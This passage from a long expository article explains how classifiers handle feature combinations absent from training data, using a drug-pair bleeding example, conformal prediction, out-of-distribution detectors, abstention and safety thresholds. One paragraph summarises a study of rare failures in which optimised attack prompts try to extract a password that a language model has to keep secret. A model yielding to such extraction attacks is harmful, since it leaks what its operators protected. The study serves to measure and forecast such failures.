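the outcomes for each drug alone have exactly the same distribution as before, at every dose. But the effects of the drugs now add up for each patient, and the median for both drugs is 4.4 instead of 7.4. The theorem excludes this rule because it requires every function containing ε to involve at least two features. No amount of single-drug data could show whether that requirement is right. Measurement error causes a related problem. An inaccurate instrument also spreads out the readings, but that spread says nothing about how a patient would respond to a second drug.

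### How well DExtrI predicts real combinations

Šola and colleagues tested the method on two laboratory screens of cancer drugs. In the O'Neil screen, they trained on 11,856 measurements of cancer cells exposed to one of 38 drugs and tested on 358,560 measurements of cells exposed to two. The ALMANAC screen had about 1.4 million single-drug measurements and 2 million combinations.

They also used eight tables showing how a small neural network's error rate depends on five settings, such as its width and learning rate. The training data varied one setting at a time, giving 39 distinct configurations, and the test data varied all five. The table shows the mean squared error on the combinations for both screens and three of these eight tasks.

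| Test data | DExtrI | Additive network | Engression | Ordinary network | Linear regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Neil | 1.05 | 1.68 | 1.48 | 2.52 | 1.76 |
| ALMANAC | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.87 |
| Settings, credit_g | 1.66 | 2.26 | 2.10 | 4.08 | 3.92 |
| Settings, segment | 1.30 | 1.37 | 1.30 | 2.61 | 2.04 |
| Settings, blood_transfusion | 3.38 | 3.12 | 1.83 | 2.65 | 2.21 |

The additive network adds up the outputs of separate networks, one for each feature, so it can't represent interactions. Engression is an earlier method that also puts noise inside its functions. DExtrI had the lowest error on O'Neil and on seven of the eight tasks with network settings, though its lead over Engression on segment was negligible. On ALMANAC, DExtrI's error was 12% higher than the additive network's. Nothing in the single-drug data indicated that the ranking would differ between the two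 screens.

A method's error can be lower than that of other methods and still be large. Šola and colleagues divided outcomes by their standard deviation in the training data, so a mean squared error of 1 corresponds to a typical error as large as the spread of the single-drug outcomes. DExtrI's error exceeded 1 on O'Neil and on all eight tasks with network settings.

Their artificial data show more directly how much of an interaction DExtrI recovers, because the baseline, an additive network, recovers none. With 40 features and three interacting pairs, DExtrI's error was 23% below the baseline's when the interaction was a smooth nonlinear function of the sum of two features. The error was only 5% below the baseline's when the interaction was a product of two features, which the theorem excludes.

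The results were more consistent on six datasets in which each training row had one feature far from its usual value and the others close to theirs. Such rows contain a little direct information about combinations, since the other features still vary slightly. DExtrI had the lowest average error on all six datasets at each of three training sizes. On power plant data, its error fell from 5.05 to 0.52 as the share of rows used for training rose from 10% to 25%.

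### Images and genetic changes

Similar guarantees exist for networks that output images instead of a single number. *Additive Decoders for Latent Variables Identification and Cartesian-Product Extrapolation* (Lachapelle, Mahajan and colleagues, 2023) studies decoders, networks that turn a few underlying factors into an image. An additive decoder draws each object separately and sums the results. Under certain conditions, an additive decoder that reproduces the training images exactly also produces the correct images for new combinations of factor values, as long as each value occurred in training.

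In one experiment, the factors were the heights of two balls, and no training image showed both balls in the upper half. This is the same kind of gap as in the drug table. The additive decoder could draw both balls high, but a non-additive one couldn't. Additivity fails when one ball hides part of the other, because the image is then no longer a sum. The theorem also covers multiplicative images if the analyst knows to take logarithms first. It requires factors that vary continuously, so it doesn't cover yes/no features.

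In biology, a perturbation is a deliberate change to a cell, such as switching off a gene or adding a drug. Von Kügelgen, Ketterer and colleagues (2025), in *Extrapolation Guarantees for Perturbation Modeling Under the Additive Latent Shift Assumption*, assume that each perturbation shifts a cell's hidden state by a fixed amount, that these shifts add up, and that an unknown nonlinear function turns the hidden state into measurements. Perturbations can therefore interact in the measurements even though they don't interact in the hidden state. They prove that if the training perturbations are varied enough, the data determine the outcome of any new perturbation that is a weighted sum of observed ones. This covers switching off two genes together if the data include each switched off alone, but not switching off a gene that nobody has perturbed. The measurements must also be detailed enough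 to reveal the hidden state, so the result doesn't apply when the only measurement is a single yes/no outcome.

On real data, the extra flexibility helped little. For about 88,600 leukaemia cells with one or two altered genes, the method of von Kügelgen and colleagues predicted unseen pairs better than earlier deep-learning models, but only about as well as a linear regression on the raw measurements. They suggest that noise may be the reason. The linear model's success doesn't prove that genes combine additively, since noise could hide interactions from every method. On a second dataset, all methods fell well short of a benchmark that predicted half of the cells with each pair from the other half.

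### A synergistic pair and XOR

Suppose drugs A and B do more harm together than their separate effects suggest (synergy), and 30% of patients on both would bleed. The additive and multiplicative rules still predict 7% and 10%. Low-rank completion can do better if the synergy shows at low doses, but not if it appears only when both doses are high. DExtrI can work for a numeric outcome if both drugs and the variation between patients act through the same smooth mechanism.

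None of these methods can handle a drug that does nothing alone but makes another drug dangerous. For example, drug A might block the enzyme that clears drug B from the body. Patients on A alone would look like patients on neither drug, so f(1,0) = f(0,0), and both simple rules reduce to f(1,1) = f(0,1). In low-rank completion, the row for A is a copy of the row for no drug, unless some observed pair shows the effect. DExtrI gives A a weight of zero in every interaction, and the perturbation model gives it a shift of zero. All of them predict that adding A to B changes nothing.

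The additive rule, the multiplicative rule and DExtrI all fail on XOR, the earlier case in which the two drugs cancel each other out. With a bleed coded as 1 and no bleed as 0, the additive rule gives 1 + 1 − 0 = 2, which a classifier would wrongly treat as a bleed. The multiplicative rule divides by zero. DExtrI learns from the spread of outcomes among patients on the same drugs, and here there is none because those patients all have the same outcome.

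If the hospital instead codes no bleed as 1 and a bleed as −1, the table becomes the one Abbe and colleagues used to test neural networks. The multiplicative rule then predicts the missing cell correctly, and the additive rule does not. If the truth were "A or B", which fits the same training rows, the additive rule's prediction would be the correct one.

### Evidence for an assumption

Nobody can check a structural assumption on the missing cells, because they have no outcomes to compare with the predictions. Šola and colleagues face this problem when choosing K, the number of interaction functions. They usually set K to one and report that moderate changes make little difference. But they note that this insensitivity is "not easily detectable from axis-aligned training data alone", meaning data with one active feature per row, and that a test set is a better guide. In some of their artificial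 datasets, an intermediate K gave the lowest error on combinations, but they could not have seen this from the training errors. It is still unknown how well the method works when its assumptions are only roughly true.

Observed combinations can provide indirect evidence about whether an assumption holds for missing ones. An analyst can withhold observed pairs of drugs, as in Valentin's test, and see how well the assumption predicts them. Von Kügelgen and colleagues mention formal tests for interactions in a hidden space, which also need data on both single perturbations and pairs. In a large table, the analyst can also check whether the observed blocks have low rank. These checks can refute an assumption for the observed combinations, but they can support it for the missing ones only if the two groups are alike.

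Selection often makes the missing combinations different from the observed ones. In the earlier example of 100 drug pairs, half of the missing pairs were dangerous, but only one of the observed pairs was. If the dangerous pairs are the ones that interact, a rule that ignores interactions would pass nearly every check on the observed pairs and then fail on half of the missing ones. The O'Neil and ALMANAC drug screens are a milder example, because the assumption that worked better in one worked worse in the other.

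Knowing the mechanism can support an assumption without data from similar pairs. Suppose pharmacologists know that the two drugs cause bleeds by separate routes and that neither affects how the body handles the other. The chances of avoiding a bleed should then multiply, which gives 0.96 × 0.95 / 0.98 = 0.931, or a risk of 6.9%. This is a reason to prefer the additive figure of 7% to the multiplicative figure of 10%. If both drugs instead depend on the same enzyme, there is good reason to distrust both figures.

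A few records from elsewhere of patients on both drugs can expose a large error in the prediction, but not a small one. If the additive prediction is 7% and the true risk is 10%, about 500 such patients are needed for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If the true risk were 30%, 20 patients would be enough, because the chance that four or more of them bleed would be 89%, compared with 5% if the risk were 7%.

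## Whether a classifier can recognise a combination it has not seen

A wrong prediction for a patient on both drugs would do less harm if it came with a warning that no patient in the training data had taken both. Most classifiers give a probability with each answer, which might serve as this warning. Researchers have also built separate detectors that compare a new case with the training data.

### What a stated probability measures

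The decision tree returns a 5% risk for patients on drug B alone and the same 5% for patients on both drugs. The first figure is based on 1,500 outcomes and the second on none, but a doctor can't tell that from the output. If the tree gives a yes/no answer, it predicts "no bleed" with 95% confidence for both groups.

Good calibration doesn't help a classifier recognise a combination it has not seen. A classifier is calibrated if, among all cases with a stated risk of 5%, about 5% have the outcome, and the tree is calibrated on its own table. Suppose the hospital then applies it to 1,500 new patients on B alone and 15 on both, and 40% of the 15 bleed. The tree gives all 1,515 patients a risk of 5%, and about 81 of them, or 5.3%, bleed. The tree would still pass a calibration check, because chance alone moves such a rate by about half a point. Even a classifier that gave every patient the same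 risk, 2.95%, would be perfectly calibrated on the table.

*Towards Safe Machine Learning for CPS* (Gu and Easwaran, 2019), a paper on computer-controlled machines, explains why a classifier can be confident where it has no data. Confidence usually grows with distance from the decision boundary, where the predicted class changes. If rows of both classes overlap near the boundary, the data determine its position, and low confidence there is reasonable. In an empty region, only the model's assumptions determine the boundary's position, so a case can lie far from it and receive high confidence that no data justify. In one example, a classifier used two distance sensors to predict whether a robot was turning sharply right. It was almost 100% accurate on its training rows but 66% accurate on test rows that the training rows did not represent. Its confidence stayed very high in regions with no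 training rows.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction returns a set of labels and guarantees how often the set contains the true one. In a common version, the analyst sets aside n rows with known outcomes and gives each row the score 1 − p, where p is the classifier's probability for the row's true label. The analyst then sorts the scores from lowest to highest and, for 90% coverage, takes the score in position 0.9 × (n + 1), rounded up, as the cut-off q. The set for a new case contains every label whose score is at most q.

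In the drug table, the patients who didn't bleed have scores of 0.02, 0.04 or 0.05. They make up 97% of all patients, and the 90% position falls among those with 0.05, so q is 0.05. With the tree, every patient then gets the set {no bleed}. The set is right for 97% of patients, well above the required 90%, and wrong for every patient who bleeds. Suppose one patient in 1,000 takes both drugs, the tree still gives them a risk of 5%, and all of them bleed. Their sets never contain the true label, but overall coverage falls by only a tenth of a percentage point.

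With logistic regression, the set for a patient on both drugs would be empty, because "no bleed" scores 0.097 and "bleed" scores 0.903. An empty set may alert the doctor, but it appears because the predicted risk is higher than for any group in the table. A missing combination with a low predicted risk would not produce an empty set.

A guarantee for each kind of patient would be more useful, but no method can provide an informative one without assumptions about how outcomes depend on the features. The hospital's records look the same whether all patients on both drugs would bleed or none would. To have 90% coverage for these patients in both situations, a method must include "bleed" at least 90% of the time and "no bleed" at least 90% of the time. It must therefore return both labels at least 80% of the time, and an answer with both labels gives the doctor no information. The same argument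 applies to any input that the training data are unlikely to contain, which is practically every input when features such as weight vary continuously.

The method can guarantee coverage for each group if the analyst defines the groups in advance and each has enough rows with known outcomes. For 90% coverage, a group needs at least nine rows, because with eight the formula requires the ninth-lowest score and there are only eight. For smaller groups, the method returns every label. If the hospital made patients on both drugs a separate group, they would get the set {bleed, no bleed}, which correctly shows that the method cannot rule out either outcome. However, someone would have to think of that group first.

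All these guarantees also require the held-out rows and future cases to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. Gu and Easwaran name this requirement as a limit of the method. The assumption fails when doctors start to prescribe a pair of drugs they used to avoid.

### Range checks, distance and density

Four simple detectors give the following values for the drug table:

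| Drugs taken | Values outside their usual range | Entries that differ from the nearest training row | Squared Mahalanobis distance | Training rows with the same pair of values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0.7 | 6,000 |
| A only | 0 | 0 | 3.0 | 2,500 |
| B only | 0 | 0 | 5.7 | 1,500 |
| Both | 0 | 1 | 11.3 | 0 |

The range check tests one feature at a time. Zoppi, Ceccarelli and Bondavalli (2023), in *Ensembling Uncertainty Measures to Improve Safety of Black-Box Classifiers*, use a version that counts how many of a case's values fall outside each feature's normal range. Such a check would catch an age of 400 but not any combination of ordinary values. The patient on both drugs passes because each drug is common in the table.

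A nearest-neighbour detector measures how far a new case is from the closest training rows. It works here because every patient without the missing pair has an exact match in the table. Exact matches are uncommon in wider tables. With twenty evenly split yes/no features and 100,000 training rows, about 77% of new cases differ from their nearest training row in one entry, and another 14% differ in two or more. A patient with a missing pair may also differ in just one entry, and so look typical.

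The Mahalanobis distance takes account of how much each feature varies and how the features correlate. Its square is

(x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

where x is the new case, μ holds the average of each feature and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records the variances and correlations. The pair scores highest in the table above, partly because patients on A never took B. Extra features dilute this signal. If the hospital recorded 48 more features that were unrelated to the drugs and roughly normally distributed, the average score would rise to 50, and a patient on both drugs would score about 59. About one ordinary patient in six would score higher.

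Density scores estimate how crowded the region around a case is. Gu and Easwaran grow a tree that separates the training rows from imaginary points spread evenly over the feature space. They score each region by its number of rows and its width along each feature, giving more weight to features that matter more for prediction. Two splits could isolate the empty cell in the drug table, but in a table with many features, the tree may never split on both drugs in the same branch. The weighting is another weakness. A drug that is dangerous only when taken with another would get little weight, because the training rows never show that danger.

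A different approach uses an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses a row and then rebuilds it. A large difference between the original and rebuilt rows suggests that the row is unlike the training data. But a network that has learned to copy the two drug columns separately would rebuild the pair missing from the training data without error.

### Disagreement within an ensemble

An ensemble is a group of classifiers trained for the same task, and many detectors treat disagreement among its members as a sign of uncertainty. In one of the measures that Zoppi and colleagues use, each member learns from a different part of the training data. Disagreement is a poor signal when all members have the same default for a missing combination. If every tree in an ensemble splits on drug B first, the trees' predictions for a patient on both drugs vary by about 0.6 percentage points around 5%, exactly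 as they do for a patient on B alone.

An ensemble of logistic regressions behaves similarly. If each member learns from a resampled version of the drug table and has no interaction term, about 95% of the members will predict a risk between 7% and 13% for the pair. This range reflects sampling error in the three observed rates but not uncertainty about the interaction, which every member fixes at zero.

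Neural networks with different random starting weights could disagree more, since the data don't determine the weight of a unit that responds only to the pair, but repeated runs in Abbe and colleagues' experiments learned nearly the same wrong function. Combining different kinds of model gives a wider spread, such as the 4.4% to 9.7% from the six models earlier. But all six still predict "no bleed", so a detector that compares only their answers would find no disagreement.

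Different kinds of model also tend to fail on the same cases. *Fail-Controlled Classifiers* (Khokhar, Zoppi and colleagues, 2025) tested classifiers on three tables about network attacks, software errors and equipment faults. On average, a decision tree and a logistic regression that withheld its least confident answers were wrong on the same cases about 6% of the time. If their errors had been independent, this would have happened about 0.8% of the time.

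### Looking up combinations

The most direct way to detect an unseen combination is to store every combination of t feature values found in the training data and check each new case against the list. With t = 2, this flags a patient taking two drugs that no training patient took together, however many other features the table has. A case with twenty features contains 190 pairs, which a computer can look up almost instantly. Numeric features such as age must first be divided into bands, and the choice of bands affects which combinations count as missing.

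Choosing t is harder. At t = 2, the detector passes a patient with a missing 3-way combination if the table contains all three pairs. Larger values of t catch more gaps but also produce more false alarms. Suppose a table has 100,000 rows and twenty features, each with ten equally common values. A 3-way combination occurs in 100 rows on average, so practically none are missing. A 4-way combination occurs in ten rows on average, but each new case contains 4,845 of them, and about one case in five has at least one that is missing. At t = 5, nearly every case does, which makes the alarm useless. Checking full rows has the same problem.

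A flag also doesn't show whether the missing combination matters. The lookup would flag drug A on a Sunday the same way as drug A with drug B. A pharmacist could restrict the list to combinations with a plausible effect on bleeding, but the detector would then miss any dangerous combination that the pharmacist overlooked.

### Tests on real tables

An early test on medical data showed that density can help identify less reliable predictions even when confidence is high. Gu and Easwaran trained a neural network to tell benign from malignant breast tumours using 30 measurements taken from images of cells. They took the predictions made with at least 80% confidence and grouped them by density score. In the denser regions, which held three quarters of these cases, the network was 91.6% accurate with an average confidence of 99.2%. In the sparser regions it was 82.1% accurate, but its average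 confidence was still 98.1%.

The size of this gap depended on the density threshold. A higher threshold, which split the cases almost in half, reduced the difference in accuracy from 9.5 percentage points to 2.8. For neural networks on a robot-navigation task, the gap was between 0.4 and 1.2 points. The test rows were a random sample of the same data, so the test could measure accuracy where rows are sparse, but not where some process keeps them out of the data.

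Wu, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *CCD*, tested detectors for tabular foundation models on a harder problem. The detectors had to flag rows of a class absent from the training rows, while accepting rows of known classes from new groups, such as new people or courses. In a hospital, for example, a detector would have to accept a patient from a new ward who has a familiar disease but flag one whose disease was missing from the training data. The researchers withheld one class from each of 14 tables. They scored each detector by ROC-AUC, given here in percent, which measures how reliably it ranks rows of the unknown class as more foreign than rows of known classes. Guessing would score 50.

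With the training rows held fixed, 13 of 14 detectors scored known-class rows from new groups as more foreign than similar rows from familiar groups. Replacing the familiar-group rows with new-group rows lowered ROC-AUC by up to 20.3 points, even though the unknown-class rows stayed the same. In one table of hand gestures, the typical confidence of the foundation model TabPFN was 0.98 for familiar groups, 0.76 for the unknown class and 0.51 for new groups. A confidence threshold would therefore have rejected many valid cases before it rejected the unknown ones.

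Confidence and distance failed in different ways. On three tables, the classifier assigned higher confidence to rows far from the training data, and the ROC-AUC of confidence fell to between 13 and 23, far worse than guessing. Nearest-neighbour distance scored 83 to 86 on two of these tables because it responded to differences that the model's output did not reflect. But it also flagged rows from known classes only because their group was new.

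Wu and colleagues explain the first effect with a simplified model of how a foundation model uses its training rows:

p(y | x) = (α × π(y) + Σᵢ β(dᵢ) × 1[yᵢ = y]) / (α + Σᵢ β(dᵢ))

Here π(y) is the prior probability of class y, α is the weight of the prior, and dᵢ is the distance from the new case x to training row i. The weight β shrinks as dᵢ grows, and 1[yᵢ = y] is 1 if row i has label y and 0 otherwise. Far from all training rows, every β is close to zero and the prediction returns to the prior, whatever the true class. This is an idealisation that doesn't fit the three tables with rising confidence.

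Even if the model held exactly, it would give no warning about the drug pair, because a missing combination can be too close to the training data for confidence to fall. If patients who differ in one drug get a weight of 0.1 and those who differ in both get 0.01, the 10,000 patients count as 460 rows. With a prior weight of 1, the formula gives a bleeding risk of about 4%, or 96% confidence in "no bleed".

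The researchers' own detector, CCD, is designed to learn what a valid row from a new group looks like. It holds out some groups from the training rows, scores their rows against the rest, and uses these scores as the reference for future cases. It then combines three distances with the model's confidence. Its average ROC-AUC was 81.8, compared with 74.2 for nearest neighbours and 56.6 for confidence alone. But when the threshold was set so that CCD classified 95% of one kind of row correctly, it misclassified about half of the other kind.

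These experiments test new groups and unknown classes, not missing combinations specifically. A new group may contain new combinations, but it may also contain new values or a different relation between features and label. CCD's procedure could be adapted by removing the rows that contain an observed pair of values and checking whether a detector flags them, but Wu and colleagues did not try this.

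### When to withhold an answer

Abstention means withholding a prediction and passing the case to a person or a fallback procedure. A classic rule, from work by C. Chow in 1970, compares the chance of an error with the cost of withholding. If a wrong answer costs 1 and withholding costs c, the classifier should withhold its answer when

1 − max p(y | x) > c

where the maximum is over the possible labels y. A rule that withholds every answer with a confidence below 80% therefore treats a referral as one fifth as costly as an error.

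Some medical errors do more harm than others. Suppose that missing a bleed carries a loss of 100, an unnecessary precaution 10 and a referral to a specialist 6. For a patient with bleeding risk p, the expected loss is 100p for answering "no bleed" and 10(1 − p) for answering "bleed". Referral has the lowest expected loss when p is between 6% and 40%, because both answers then have an expected loss above 6.

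This rule minimises expected loss if p is the true risk, but for a combination missing from the training data, p is only the model's default estimate. Logistic regression gives a patient on both drugs a risk of 9.7%, so the rule leads to a referral. The decision tree gives 5%, so the rule outputs "no bleed". If the true risk is 30%, that output has an expected loss of 30 units, five times the loss from a referral. Gu and Easwaran therefore add a second condition and accept a prediction only if both the model's confidence and the density score exceed their thresholds.

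### Measured trade-offs

Khokhar and colleagues describe a classifier as fail-controlled if it has checks that withhold doubtful answers. One check requires at least 80% confidence, and another uses a second classifier to inspect the input. The table shows results for a random forest with both checks and for two models with only the confidence check. All figures except those in the last column are shares of all cases.

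| Data | Model and checks | Errors without checks | Errors with checks | Answers withheld | Share of withheld answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network attacks | Random forest, both checks | 12.3% | 2.5% | 22.3% | 43.9% |
| Software errors | Random forest, both checks | 6.2% | 1.4% | 9.2% | 52.3% |
| Equipment faults | Random forest, both checks | 12.6% | about 0% | 12.6% | 99.2% |
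| Network attacks | Logistic regression, confidence only | 24.5% | 1.7% | 62.1% | 36.7% |
| Network attacks | Random forest, confidence only | 12.3% | 12.3% | 0.1% | 29.7% |

The checks withheld nearly all the wrong answers and very few correct ones on the equipment data, but withheld more correct answers than wrong ones on the network data. The same confidence threshold withheld most of the logistic regression's answers and almost none of the random forest's, so a threshold that suits one model can be useless for another.

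The researchers also tested unknown kinds of input by leaving some types of attack or fault out of the training data. The confidence check on the random forest withheld between 0% and 4% of these cases, while the input check withheld between 82% and 100%. The article doesn't say which rows the input check was trained on, so it is unclear how well it would work on a truly new kind of input. A new kind of attack may also look more unusual than two familiar drugs in the same patient.

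Zoppi and colleagues built a wrapper called SPROUT that computes nine kinds of uncertainty measure. A random forest then uses these measures to decide whether to withhold the classifier's answer. On one set of network data, a logistic regression had an error rate of 22.6%. SPROUT removed all of these errors by withholding 22.6% of the answers, so almost every withheld answer was wrong. On another set, SPROUT halved a decision tree's errors, but only 60% of the answers it withheld were wrong, and the share of cases with a correct answer fell from 85.2% to 80.2%.

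SPROUT relies mainly on agreement among classifiers. Agreement measures accounted for 87% of the importance scores in its random forest, and range checks for 3%. Relying on agreement seems to work for ordinary errors, but it is a weakness for missing combinations, because classifiers that share a default will agree on a wrong answer.

### A fallback that can handle the case

Withholding an answer reduces harm only if the fallback does better on the same cases. For the random forest on the network data, let f be the fallback's error rate on the withheld 22.3%. The overall error rate is then

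2.5% + 22.3% × f

The total error rate is 4.7% if the fallback is wrong 10% of the time, and rises to 12.3%, the same as without any checks, if the fallback is wrong 43.9% of the time. Every 10,000 cases would also produce about 2,230 referrals, and overworked reviewers may make more mistakes.

Safe fallbacks differ between systems. Khokhar and colleagues point out that a car can brake or hand control to the driver and a train can stop, but an aircraft in flight can't shut down. If the classifier refers the drug pair to a doctor at the same hospital, the doctor has no more outcome records to consult than the classifier had. The referral helps if the doctor can choose another drug, ask a pharmacologist about the pair or monitor the patient closely for bleeding.

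## How missing combinations become a safety risk

An error on a missing combination does harm only if the combination occurs in use and the error changes what somebody does. The expected loss per case from such errors is

share of cases with the combination × chance of an error on such a case × cost of the error

A film service may lack data on millions of combinations of viewing habits, but a poor recommendation does little harm. Even a rare drug pair deserves attention, however, because a missed bleed can kill a patient.

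### A decision threshold for the two drugs

Suppose a protective treatment prevents severe bleeds. Missing a bleed costs 15 units, and treating a patient who would not have bled costs 1. For a patient with bleeding risk p, the expected loss is 15p if the doctor waits and 1 − p if the doctor treats. Treatment is the better choice when

15p > 1 − p, so p > 1/16 = 6.25%

| True risk on both drugs | Expected loss from waiting | Expected loss from treating |
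|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.30 | 0.98 |
| 5% | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| 6.25% | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| 9.7% | 1.46 | 0.90 |
| 30% | 4.50 | 0.70 |

Of the six models fitted to the drug table, three estimate a risk below this threshold and three above it. Nearest neighbours, the random forest and the decision tree put the risk for a patient on both drugs at 5% or less, so a doctor who relied on them would wait. The additive model, logistic regression and the boosted trees put it at 7% or more, so the doctor would treat. If the true risk is 30%, waiting causes 4.5 units of harm per patient and treating causes 0.7. If the true risk is 2%, treating is the more harmful choice, but it does less harm than waiting does when the risk is 30%.

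The difference barely affects the average loss. Suppose the true risk is 30% and one patient in 2,000 takes both drugs. Doctors who follow the decision tree treat nobody, and the average loss is 0.4445 units per patient. Treating only the patients on both drugs would lower it by 0.4%, to 0.4426. In a test on 10,000 patients, chance alone would move the average by about 0.026 units, more than ten times that reduction.

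The number of people harmed can still be large, because a classifier repeats the same error wherever people use it. If 1,000 hospitals that each treat 10,000 patients a year adopted the tree, 5,000 of their patients a year would take both drugs, and 1,500 of those would have a bleed that treatment could have prevented.

The share of patients taking both drugs can also change. If it rose to 5%, the average loss would be 0.65 units with the tree and 0.46 if doctors treated everyone taking both drugs. The classifier might cause this rise, since a predicted risk of 5% could reassure doctors who had avoided prescribing the drugs together.

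### A definition of safety

Engineers usually mean more by safety than a low average loss. Varshney and Alemzadeh (2016), in *On the Safety of Machine Learning*, define safety as minimising both risk and epistemic uncertainty about harm. A harm is an unwanted outcome severe enough to exceed some threshold. Risk is the expected severity of outcomes when their probabilities are known. Epistemic uncertainty is a lack of knowledge that someone could in principle obtain, such as the bleeding rate in patients who take two particular drugs together.

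Standard training lowers risk by minimising the average loss on the training rows. Varshney and Alemzadeh give several reasons why this isn't enough for safety. The training rows may come from a different distribution than future cases, and they may leave large parts of the feature space empty. The usual loss functions also measure the distance between prediction and truth instead of the harm a mistake does to people.

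Another reason is that averages are reliable only over many cases. If the true risk of a bleed is 30%, a hospital with five patients a year on both drugs would expect 1.5 bleeds a year. But in any one year it has a 16% chance of seeing three or more and a 17% chance of seeing none, and a year with none might look like proof that the pair is safe.

Uncertainty can change the right decision even when the best guess stays the same. Suppose a doctor accepts the tree's 5% as a best guess but represents her doubt about it as a normal distribution on the log-odds scale, with a standard deviation of 1. The average risk is then 7.3%, because the true risk could be far above 5% but can't be far below it. That exceeds the 6.25% threshold, so the doctor should treat.

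This calculation turns the doubt into a probability distribution. Some decision theorists think that one can always do so, but Varshney and Alemzadeh keep risk and uncertainty apart. One of the strategies they discuss borrows from the safety margins of mechanical engineering. It chooses the model h that minimises

max over θ of [R(h, θ) − R*(θ)]

Here θ is the unknown quantity, R(h, θ) is the model's risk if θ is the truth, and R*(θ) is the lowest risk achievable by a model designed for θ. For the drug pair, θ is the true bleeding rate, which we assume lies between 1.5% and 43%, the range from the earlier Bayesian analysis. The risk of waiting is at most 5.88 units above that of the best decision, and the risk of treating is at most 0.76 units above it, so treating is the better choice by this measure.

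Applying a rule like this to every missing combination would lead to a lot of unnecessary treatment. Suppose that some missing pairs carry a 30% risk and the rest carry 2%. If patients are spread evenly across the missing pairs, treating all of them lowers the expected loss only if more than about 15% of those pairs are dangerous. Half of the missing pairs were dangerous in the earlier example of 100 drug pairs, so treatment would be right there, but not if the pairs were missing by chance and few were dangerous.

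Varshney and Alemzadeh recommend that a person always examine a case with a rare combination of features. A classifier can abstain in this way when the decision is about a prescription, but when a machine has milliseconds to respond, the only option they see is to stop it in a reasonable way.

### One error in a billion

How rare errors must be depends on how much risk people will tolerate. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a US expert committee report from the National Academies, treats safety risk as a function of how often harm occurs and how severe it is. It calls a system safe when that risk is below a socially accepted level. For commercial jets in 2022, the fatality risk was 0.11 per million flights. At that rate, a person who took one flight a day would have a fatal accident about once in 25,000 years.

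The committee chaired by George Pappas contrasts 97.0% accuracy on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, with a common requirement of one error in a billion for safety-critical systems. *Making Machine Learning Safer in High-Stakes Settings* (Frueh, 2025) describes a webinar in which Pappas said that people in machine learning "may be happy with a performance of 95 or 97 percent".

This comparison is rough. The committee's 97% figure comes from a 2019 paper, so it shouldn't be read as the current record, and an error on a photograph isn't equivalent to the failure of a whole aircraft or car. The committee doesn't expect a learned component to meet the one-in-a-billion target alone. It wants engineers to design systems that meet the target even though their components don't, for instance by adding radar that can detect an obstacle when a camera fails.

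Testing can't practically confirm that a failure rate is below one in a billion. By the 3/n rule, showing this with 95% confidence takes about three billion independent trials without a failure. A single failure would raise the requirement to about 4.7 billion. At one trial per patient, a hospital with 10,000 patients a year would need 300,000 years to complete three billion trials.

Even far weaker claims about a rare combination take many patients to test. To show that the classifier misses a bleed in fewer than 1% of patients on both drugs, a hospital needs about 300 such patients with no missed bleeds. If one patient in 2,000 takes both drugs, a random sample would have to include about 600,000 patients. If the hospital never prescribes the pair, no random sample of its patients is large enough.

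Adding a second classifier as a backup may not help much, because different models tend to fail on the same cases. If two classifiers each fail on one case in 1,000, and always on the same missing combination, they still fail together on one case in 1,000.

The National Academies propose dividing a system's intended operating conditions into scenarios, setting an accuracy target for each, and collecting data to meet it. Training can give more weight to errors in scenarios where they would do more harm. This keeps the classifier from gaining accuracy in common scenarios by losing it in rare ones, but reweighting can't help with a scenario that has no training examples.

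The committee also concedes that collecting data for every combination of inputs is infeasible. For combinations that lie between those in the training data, it assumes smoothness, meaning that the right response should lie between the responses to similar inputs. This assumption doesn't cover patients who take both drugs, because no mixture of "neither", "A only" and "B only" produces that combination.

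### Forecasting failures absent from the evaluation data

If a test can't be large enough to contain the worst failures, one might try to extrapolate from near misses. Jones and colleagues proposed a way to do this in 2025. Evaluators give every input a continuous risk score that measures how close the system came to failing. They then fit a straight line to the highest scores:

log S(τ) ≈ aτ + b

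where S(τ) is the share of inputs with a score above τ. For example, suppose that one input in 100 scores above 4.6 and one in 1,000 scores above 6.9. Each tenfold increase in rarity adds 2.3, so the line predicts that one input in a million will score above 13.8.

Schwarzer and Niekum show in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) how this forecast goes wrong when the evaluation data lack a rare kind of input. Suppose this kind makes up one input in 100,000 and always scores 20. An evaluation set of 1,000 inputs has a 99% chance of containing none, but a million inputs in use would contain about ten. The forecast is 13.8, but the worst score in use would be at least 20.

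Part of the forecast error is noise, which under the usual fitting method tends to make the forecast too high. Another part comes from curvature in the true relationship and can push the forecast either way. A missing kind of input always pushes it down. *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*, an earlier version of the paper, states in its abstract that over-prediction is the direction that favours safety and that a missed rare failure mode offsets it. An evaluator therefore can't assume that the forecast will err on the side of safety.

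The researchers also tested eleven language models on real user prompts marked as toxic. The risk score was the probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast for the worst prompt was too low for all eleven models. This doesn't prove that missing kinds of prompt were responsible, because curvature can also make the forecast too low.

The proposed remedy is to fine-tune the model until its worst scores follow the forecast line. In one experiment, a language model had to keep a password secret, and specially optimised attacks made up 0.32% of the prompts. A typical evaluation set of 44 prompts contained none of these attacks. Fine-tuning reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60. In a second experiment, a simulated agent had to avoid traps that appeared in about 0.15% of its environments. Fine-tuning reduced the error there by a factor of 14, but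 simply training the agent to perform better reduced it by a factor of 15.

This remedy has limited value for a combination nobody has recorded. It requires large training sets that include the rare kind of input, and Schwarzer and Niekum tested only on kinds of input that were in the model's training data. The forecast also needs a score that responds to the danger. If the score were the decision tree's predicted bleeding risk, patients on both drugs would score the same as patients on B alone, so even a huge evaluation would not reveal the danger.

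### A truck seen once in fog

Instead of extrapolating from an overall score, evaluators can report how much evidence they have for each combination of conditions. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, did this for a neural network that detects objects in photographs of roads. They divided the photographs by weather and time of day, then estimated the share of objects that the network detected in each situation. If it detected r of n objects, the estimate and its uncertainty are

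estimate = (r + aW) / (n + W), uncertainty = W / (n + W)

Here a = 50% is the detection rate assumed before seeing any data, and W = 2 is the weight of that assumption. The first formula is the same compromise as the earlier one for pooling ten patients with a similar group.

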